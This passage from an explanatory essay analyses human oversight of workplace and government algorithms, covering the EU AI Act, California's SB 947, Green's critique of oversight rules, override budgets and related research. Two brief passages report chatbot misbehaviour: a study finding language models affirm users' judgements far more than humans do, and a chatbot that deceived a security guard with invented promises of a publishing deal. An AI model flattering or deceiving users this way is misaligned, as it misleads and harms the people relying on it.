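The regulation also weakened a separate duty covering staff who use any kind of AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that these staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The preamble cites the burden on smaller companies. Article 26 still requires training for people who oversee high-risk systems.

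### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

California's law applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "assist or replace" human discretion and that materially affects people, so a supplier gains little by calling such a product advisory. The text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covers private and public employers, but it protects only employees and applies only to discipline and dismissal. Legislators removed protections for gig workers, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), so a driver in the same position as Uber's drivers would have to prove that he was an employee before he could use the law.

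An employer may not rely *solely* on the software for these decisions. An employer whose system counted late arrivals and sent out dismissal letters by itself would break this rule. An employer that relies *primarily* on the software must direct a person to corroborate the decision. A manager who clicks "confirm" on each dismissal letter without reading it has not corroborated the decision, so the law closes the loophole that a literal reading of "solely" would leave open in Article 22.

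The employer must corroborate the software's output and notify the worker only if it relies primarily on the software. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the statute doesn't define "primarily", and much will depend on how the word is read. For example, software might flag a packer as slow, leading her supervisor to check her file and find two written complaints. If "primarily" refers to the weight of the evidence, the employer can say that it relied mostly on the complaints. If it refers to what led to the discipline, the employer may have relied primarily on the software, because nobody would otherwise have opened her file. Employers will presumably argue for the first reading.

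### Corroboration and remedies

The reviewer can corroborate the decision with data "collected or used to produce" the software's output, or with other relevant information. The statute's examples include supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. The statute lets reviewers use the system's own data, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that they must provide their own evidence.

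The difference could change the outcome of a case. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that uses timecards to flag a worker as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds in the worker's file that she was on legally protected leave, the employer can't use the output against her. But a reviewer who checked only the timecards would see the same absences and could confirm the flag. Checking a system's own data can reveal a fault like Allegheny County's, but it can't reveal facts missing from that data.

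Corroboration also does not show that the software selected workers fairly. Suppose 300 of a warehouse's 1,000 workers have been late often enough to receive a warning under company rules, and the software flags 40 of them. The reviewer can truthfully corroborate all 40 flags, although the other 260 also qualified for a warning and were not flagged. Civil rights law forbids choosing the 40 by race or age, but a reviewer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice if the software did so.

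If the reviewer concludes that the output is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision, even if her manager disagrees with her. The manager can still discipline the worker on other evidence.

An employer that relied primarily on the software must tell the worker so in a separate written notice. The notice must state that a human corroborated the output and name a contact. The worker can then ask for a meaningful description of her own data that the system used.

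The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate violations, order temporary relief, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors can sue too. Remedies include injunctions, punitive damages, legal fees and a civil penalty of $500 per violation. According to the bill digests that CalMatters reproduces, an earlier version let workers sue for damages themselves, but the legislature removed that provision.

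The official who brings such a case must first show that the employer used an automated system to make the decision. The employer must then show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the rules. This is sensible, since the employer has the records. But the employer also decides whether it relied primarily on the system and therefore has to give notice, and a worker who receives no notice may never suspect that software was involved. The AI Act does better here, because Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system at work.

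### Forty flagged workers a day

Suppose software at a logistics company flags workers for written warnings, and a supervisor reviews 40 of these flags a day, with five minutes for each. She has taken a half-day course covering the software, its known faults and automation bias. The screen shows the figures behind each flag, and her job description allows her to reject any flag. Her manager asks her to explain every rejection but never asks about the warnings she confirms.

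The table shows the company's likely position under each law if it operates in both Europe and California, bought a new system in 2028, and relies primarily on the flags. The Article 6 exemption isn't available because the system evaluates individual workers.

| Duty | Met on paper? | Met in fact? | Who would have to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enable her to understand the system and its output (Article 14) | Yes | Mostly, though she has little time to look for faults | Provider |
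| Enable her to stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Yes | Probably, but awareness may not change her decisions | Provider |
| Enable her to reject the output (Article 14) | Yes | Yes, as far as the software is concerned | Provider |
| Assign someone competent and trained (Article 26) | Yes | Yes, if the course was any good | Employer |
| Give her authority (Article 26) | Yes | Doubtful, if rejections get her into trouble | Employer |
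| Give her the necessary support (Article 26) | Unclear | Probably not | Employer |
| Have a human corroborate each output (SB 947) | Yes, if she records a check | Only for simple flags | Employer, once someone shows that it used the system |
| Send the worker a notice (SB 947) | Yes | Yes | Employer, as above |

The provider does well here because its product allows the supervisor to reject a flag, and Article 14 doesn't make the provider responsible for the manager down the corridor. The doubtful entries mostly concern the employer, and they depend on the two facts about the supervisor's day that a training certificate wouldn't show.

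Five minutes may be enough for a supervisor to compare six late arrivals with a timecard, but not to find out whether a packer was slow because she had hurt her back. If the supervisor also has to answer the manager's questions for 15 minutes each time she rejects a flag, eight rejections take two hours. Unless she works longer, that leaves 80 minutes to review 40 cases, or two minutes each. Even if the manager never threatens her, she has a reason to reject nothing, because that keeps her five minutes per case.

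The manager may have good reasons for questioning a supervisor when she rejects flags, because she could be protecting her friends. But he could also question a sample of the flags she confirms.

California's ban on retaliation may not protect the supervisor. It covers employees who use their rights under the law, complain, or help to enforce it. A worker who asks for her data is plainly covered. The supervisor is also an employee, and could argue that refusing to corroborate a misleading flag helps to enforce the law, but the text doesn't list such refusals. Even if she is covered, being asked to explain a decision may not count as retaliation.

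In Europe, the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally, could ask the company for evidence. The company would have to cooperate, and to have kept the logs under its control for at least six months. Articles 14 and 26 contain no equivalent of California's shift in the burden of proof. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it proves proper oversight. A chart would show that the company has a supervisor, but better evidence of her oversight would be the number of flags she rejected and, if the system logs them, the times at which she opened and closed each case. Her conversations with the manager probably wouldn't appear in any log.

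The California penalty might not persuade the company to give her more time. Ten more minutes per case would take 400 minutes a day, which would cost about $267 at a hypothetical $40 an hour for a supervisor. If all 40 reviews were inadequate and each counted as one violation, the penalties could reach $20,000 a day. But the extra time would save the company money only if more than about one violation in 75 led to a penalty. The threat of punitive damages and legal fees would strengthen the case for longer reviews. The case would also be stronger if the decision were a dismissal instead of a warning, because a wrongly dismissed worker has more reason to complain.

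### The reasons for the rules, and an objection

Article 14 presents oversight as a way to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. The reviewer is therefore meant to catch problems that testing and good data miss. In California, the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, pointed to workplace software that had led to mistaken dismissals. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), the office also acknowledged that employers use AI to raise productivity and save money. The state's union federation sponsored the bill, according to the California Assembly.

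Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools, according to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). He also thought its limits on customer ratings could stop companies from using automated tools to reward good workers. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), that version covered hiring, promotion and job assignments as well, and usually required employers to give notice before using the software.

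The narrower law makes some concessions to employers. Employers that follow its notice rules generally don't have to follow similar rules under other state laws, though privacy regulations can still apply. An employer and a union can also opt out through a collective agreement that expressly waives the law and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

The main objection is that both statutes regulate the reviewer more than the workplace. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". Ben Green has developed this doubt into a wider critique of oversight rules. If the logistics company replaced its supervisor with someone better trained, the new supervisor would still have 200 minutes for 40 cases and the same manager. Neither statute limits the number of cases or prevents a manager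 from questioning only rejections.

In the legislators' defence, no single number of minutes would suit both a timecard and a back injury. A general word like "support" lets an authority judge each workplace on its facts, and a strict authority could decide that the supervisor doesn't have enough. But the objection is still a good one while employers can't tell what "support" requires.

The AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers in one situation. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical feature, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The Act sets no minimum number of reviewers or review time when software flags a worker for dismissal.

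## Proposals: test the oversight, ration overrides or change the organisation

A minimum review time would help a supervisor only if she could use the extra time to spot wrong advice. Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen on predicting defendants' behaviour, doubts that better oversight rules would make people good at this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that governments should stop relying on such rules and should have to show that a system works when staff use it before adopting it.

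### Green's two objections

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, including all ten documents he found on criminal risk scores and the Allegheny tool. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines the word precisely, but they suggest that people must be able to override the software, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information.

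His first objection is that people can't do what these policies require, because they struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Explaining the recommendations, a popular remedy, can make people trust wrong ones more. The task is also hard because an agency usually adopts software that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check the predictions.

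The heart-sound doctors and most of the mid-Atlantic judges fit this view. But "can't" is too sweeping, because Allegheny's hotline staff caught many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges. Some of his evidence about judges also shows just that they detained people whom the software recommended releasing, which was a mistake only if the recommendation was right.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. He finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, where the court accepted the COMPAS scores partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without them. But scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences. More generally, Green argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm only if staff often override it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

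This goes too far, because an algorithm that lacks the information that a child's father is in jail may still be useful to a call screener who knows it. Green would reply that people can't reliably combine the software's output with what they know themselves. In Allegheny they sometimes could, so one would have to test this office by office, which is roughly what he proposes.

### Evidence before use

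Green calls his alternative *institutional oversight*. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves staff's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The agency would then publish this justification, which would have to pass a public review before the algorithm could be used. An algorithm that violated fundamental rights would be ruled out regardless of the evidence about oversight.

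The AI Act's oversight duties mostly concern what reviewers must be able to do, whereas Green wants to know whether they do it. He mainly attributes people's reliance on bad advice to the limits of human judgement. If they follow it because of a target or a superior, a test will reveal this only if it takes place in the real office, with the usual caseload and manager. naviHealth's case managers, for example, might have done very well in a laboratory test with no length-of-stay target.

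Good tests are expensive. Suppose the benefit office wants to know whether ten more minutes per case would raise the correction rate from 33% to 43%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it needs about 370 pieces of wrong advice in each of two groups. If 15% of the advice is wrong, somebody has to investigate about 4,900 cases thoroughly to find that many. A national agency could afford this, but a small town probably couldn't. The result would also go out of date whenever the software or the caseload changed much.

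The proposal would look unnecessary if independent tests in real offices regularly found that ordinary oversight caught most errors. If agencies wrote impressive justifications and nearly all of them passed public review, the proposal would look naive, because the review would give the same false security that Green criticises.

### Blame for the person nearest the error

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the position of someone who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a *moral crumple zone*, according to EPIC's description of a talk by Elish, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Her examples come from well-known accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

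Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective who treats such a match as proof deserves some blame, but so do the people who chose the system.

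Following the advice didn't protect the Detroit detective, so *F*, the penalty for a mistaken acceptance, was not small there. A higher *F* can make people check more carefully if they have something to check. But it won't help an official pick out the wrong advice if she knows only that 15% of it is wrong. Her *p* is 0.15 in every case, so by the earlier formula she does best to follow all the advice until *F* is about 5.7 times *O*, and to override all of it above that.

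Elish argues that people may go along with a system because its design leaves them little chance to do otherwise. One remedy is to hold suppliers and senior managers responsible for the systems they choose. Inquiries would then take longer, because they would have to look beyond the person who signed off the decision, and some careless staff might get off lightly. Famous accidents can't show how often front-line staff are blamed unfairly. A broad survey of failures would count against the idea if it found that investigators blamed managers and suppliers just as readily.

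### Staff who defeat the policy

Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, have the opposite worry. A government may introduce an algorithm for a good purpose, such as giving disadvantaged jobseekers a fairer share of training, and the final decision-maker may then defeat that purpose, out of prejudice or because nobody has told them what the government wanted.

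A few overrides can be enough to defeat a policy's aim. Suppose an employment service has 20 expensive course places for 1,000 jobseekers, and the ministry wants half of them to go to people returning to work after caring for relatives. The algorithm recommends ten carers and ten others. Advisers refuse five of the carers and give their places to five people who aren't carers. The carers lose half their places, although the advisers have overridden only ten of the 1,000 recommendations, an agreement rate of 99%.

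Advisers who share the ministry's aim can also defeat it if each looks only at local cases. For example, two offices might each have 1,000 jobseekers. The northern office gives courses to 30% of its men and 30% of its women, and the southern office to 10% of each. If women make up 20% of jobseekers in the north and 80% in the south, 26% of all men get a course but only 14% of all women, although each office treated men and women equally.

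Tschiatschek and colleagues also ran simulations on a standard dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods. Their model predicted whether house prices were above the median, while limiting the influence of the proportion of Black residents and the property tax rate. Many ways of weighting these two fairness aims led to predictions that differed in no more than 1% of cases. The researchers conclude that someone who can change 1% of the decisions, about five in this dataset, can replace the intended aims with others.

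One could equally conclude that the choice of aims hardly mattered, since very different priorities changed only about five decisions. In a further test of local decision-making, accuracy ranged from 45% to 55%, where guessing would be right about half the time. Neither local strategy differed from the central one on fairness by more than roughly the margin of error. No caseworkers took part in these tests. The Kentucky judges, who overrode a release recommendation more often for Black defendants, are better evidence that staff can work against a policy.

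The researchers recommend clear limits on what the final decision-maker may change, and a careful review of the reasons when someone often departs from the advice. They also want governments to explain their aims and give caseworkers running totals of everyone's decisions. The totals would help in the two-office example and have few drawbacks. The reviews could do more harm than they appear to, because they raise *O* for people who override often and don't affect anyone who accepts all the advice.

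All this assumes that people follow or reject advice according to their own values and what they know of the policy. If advisers who knew the aims departed from them as often as those who didn't, explaining the aims would be pointless. If most overrides served the aims better than the advice did, there would be little reason to limit them. The argument also depends on the aims being legitimate, since naviHealth's targets served a strategic aim too.

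### Overrides as a limited budget

A caseworker may accept a recommendation she thinks is wrong because she is saving her overrides for a worse case. *Budgeting Discretion*, by Pokharel and colleagues, models this mathematically. The caseworker has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods. In practice, the limit might come from managers, her workload or the number of free beds.

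In each period, two households compete for one place. The default rule gives it to the more vulnerable household. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the caseworker can spend an override to give it the place instead. The gain is the difference between the two benefits. With *t* periods left, including the current one, and *k* overrides, she should spend one if

gain ≥ *V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1),

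where *V* is the highest total benefit she can expect from the remaining periods. The right-hand side is what the override would be worth if she kept it.

Suppose she has one override for two weeks. In half of all weeks, the default is already the best choice. In the other half, an override would add five months of stable housing on average. An override saved for the second week is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 months, and she should use it in the first week only for a gain of at least that much. How often this happens depends on how the gains are spread:

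| | Similar gains | Very unequal gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when an override helps | 4 or 6 months, equally likely | 1 month (90%) or 41 months (10%) |
| Average gain | 5 months | 5 months |
| Threshold in the first week | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Chance of overriding in the first week | 50% | 5% |

If the gains are similar, she should use the override at the first opportunity. If they are very unequal, she should pass up a one-month gain in the first week and hope for the rare large one. This gives her about 4.4 months on average, compared with 3.75 if she always took the first opportunity.

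Multiplying every gain by ten would also multiply the threshold by ten, so she would make the same choices. The paper's main result is that, for a broad class of distributions, how often an ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size. In one of the paper's comparisons, the average gain stays the same but very large gains become more common. The threshold rises from 0.371 to 0.581, so a gain of 0.5 would no longer justify an override.

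Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. No algorithm advised them. The researchers fitted a simple decision tree to the caseworkers' own placements, using 34 facts about each household, and counted the placements that differed from the tree's predictions, about 21%, as overrides. Some of these may be errors in the tree's predictions rather than departures from the caseworkers' usual practice.

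The odds that caseworkers would send someone to a shelter against the tree's prediction fell by about 5% for each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower in November and December than in October, when the federal fiscal year starts.

The first finding fits the model, because an override in favour of transitional housing gives up less when places are free. But it also fits the simpler idea that caseworkers fill whatever beds are free, and the researchers treat it only as a consistency check. The Monday peak could mean that caseworkers use overrides early, or that households that have waited all weekend are in a worse situation. The records don't include how much anyone gained from an override, so we can't tell from them whether caseworkers saved overrides for the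 right people.

The model also assumes that the caseworker knows exactly how much an override would help and never makes things worse, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they overrode. The model therefore shows how a good caseworker should use a limited supply of overrides, but it gives an organisation no reason to limit them. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that software should help caseworkers see when an override is worth saving, but they don't propose a cap.

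If an office did cap overrides, the effect would depend on its staff. In the imaginary office B, where 150 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and every override is right, a cap of 50 would let officials correct at most a third of the errors. Office A's 50 overrides included ten good ones. A cap of ten would raise its right decisions from 820 to 860, but only if officials kept those ten, and officials who could identify them wouldn't have made the other 40. Officials would also have to treat identical families differently, depending on whether the families arrived before the overrides ran out.

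Allegheny's hotline would be a good place to test the budget idea, because staff there believed there was an unspoken monthly limit on overrides. If their override rate doesn't depend on how many they have already used that month, the budget model doesn't describe them. A trial that gave comparable offices different caps could show whether staff allowed fewer overrides save them for the cases that matter most.

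### The people around the decision-maker

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that research on oversight focuses too much on one person and one machine. Drawing on work by Pakarinen and Huising, she argues that professionals develop their expertise through dealings with other people, so how well they oversee software depends on their relationships with colleagues, the software's developers and the people their decisions affect.

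A confident-looking score may stop a professional from asking a colleague for a second opinion. Banks expects people who consult each other less to also become less tolerant of criticism. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. That is a reason to worry about officials who consult chatbots, but it doesn't apply to numerical risk scores, which aren't tailored to please the user.

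Her point about developers is easier to apply to scores. Professionals can help collect and correct data, monitor models and explain what the software misses. Allegheny's developers might have fixed the fault in the database queries sooner if they had talked regularly with staff, who were already departing from many of the wrong scores.

On this account, people follow bad advice partly because they are isolated. The remedy, discussion with colleagues, takes staff time. The teams in Douglas County spent about twelve minutes on an average report. If four people took part (an invented number), that would be 48 minutes of staff time per report. At that rate, the logistics supervisor's 40 flags would take 32 hours of staff time a day. An organisation could reserve discussion for dismissals or unclear cases, but it would then miss errors in cases that looked clear.

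Banks offers a theory but no measurements of her own. The flight-simulator experiment in which a second crew member failed to reduce errors counts somewhat against it. A better test would give some officials extra time alone and others the same amount of staff time for discussion. If both groups corrected the same number of errors, the relationships would matter less than the extra time. Banks doesn't claim that her list of relationships is complete, but it surprisingly omits the one with a superior. Even with excellent relations with their colleagues and patients, naviHealth's case managers would still have had a target to meet.

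### The person the decision is about

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that researchers studying human oversight usually ask whether the judge, doctor or caseworker exercises sound judgement. Ji thinks they should also ask whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape what happens to them. A benefit official could spend an hour on a claim, ignore the 78 and decide correctly, and the claimant could still have no idea what was going on.

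*Opting*, a term from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, means knowingly making a choice that will change one's life and that one can't easily reverse. In Ji's view, software can make people feel that they are opting while it weakens their ability to do so. The paper opens with a security guard in Guangdong who showed his poems to a chatbot. Over several months it promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and arranged a meeting that never took place.

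The guard was using the software himself and no official was deciding about him, so his case only loosely resembles decision support. Ji's remedy of *counterfactual reparation* is more relevant. Institutions would record the assumptions behind a recommendation, let people revisit decisions, and help them regain lost opportunities. For a Polish jobseeker wrongly placed in Profile III for two years, reparation might mean a guaranteed place on a training course, since correcting the profile would not restore the lost time.

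Keeping records is fairly cheap, but providing the opportunities may take places from other people. If an employment service with 20 course places reserves five for people it wrongly refused in the past, five new applicants lose out. Ji would presumably accept this, since the paper is most concerned about people with little money or support, who are least able to recover from a wrong turn.

Ji argues that people who receive recommendations accept them because one path comes to look realistic and they stop noticing the alternatives, especially if they have few other sources of advice. This does little to explain why an official signs off on a recommendation. It is also a philosophical argument without data, but an agency could test its practical side. It could give a random group of claimants a full explanation and an independent adviser, then compare them with other claimants on how many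 wrong decisions they got reversed and how they were doing a year later. If they did no better, the money would be better spent on the officials.

A right to object is unlikely to be enough by itself. Most people who were denied nursing-home care under Medicare Advantage never appealed, even though appeals nearly always succeeded.
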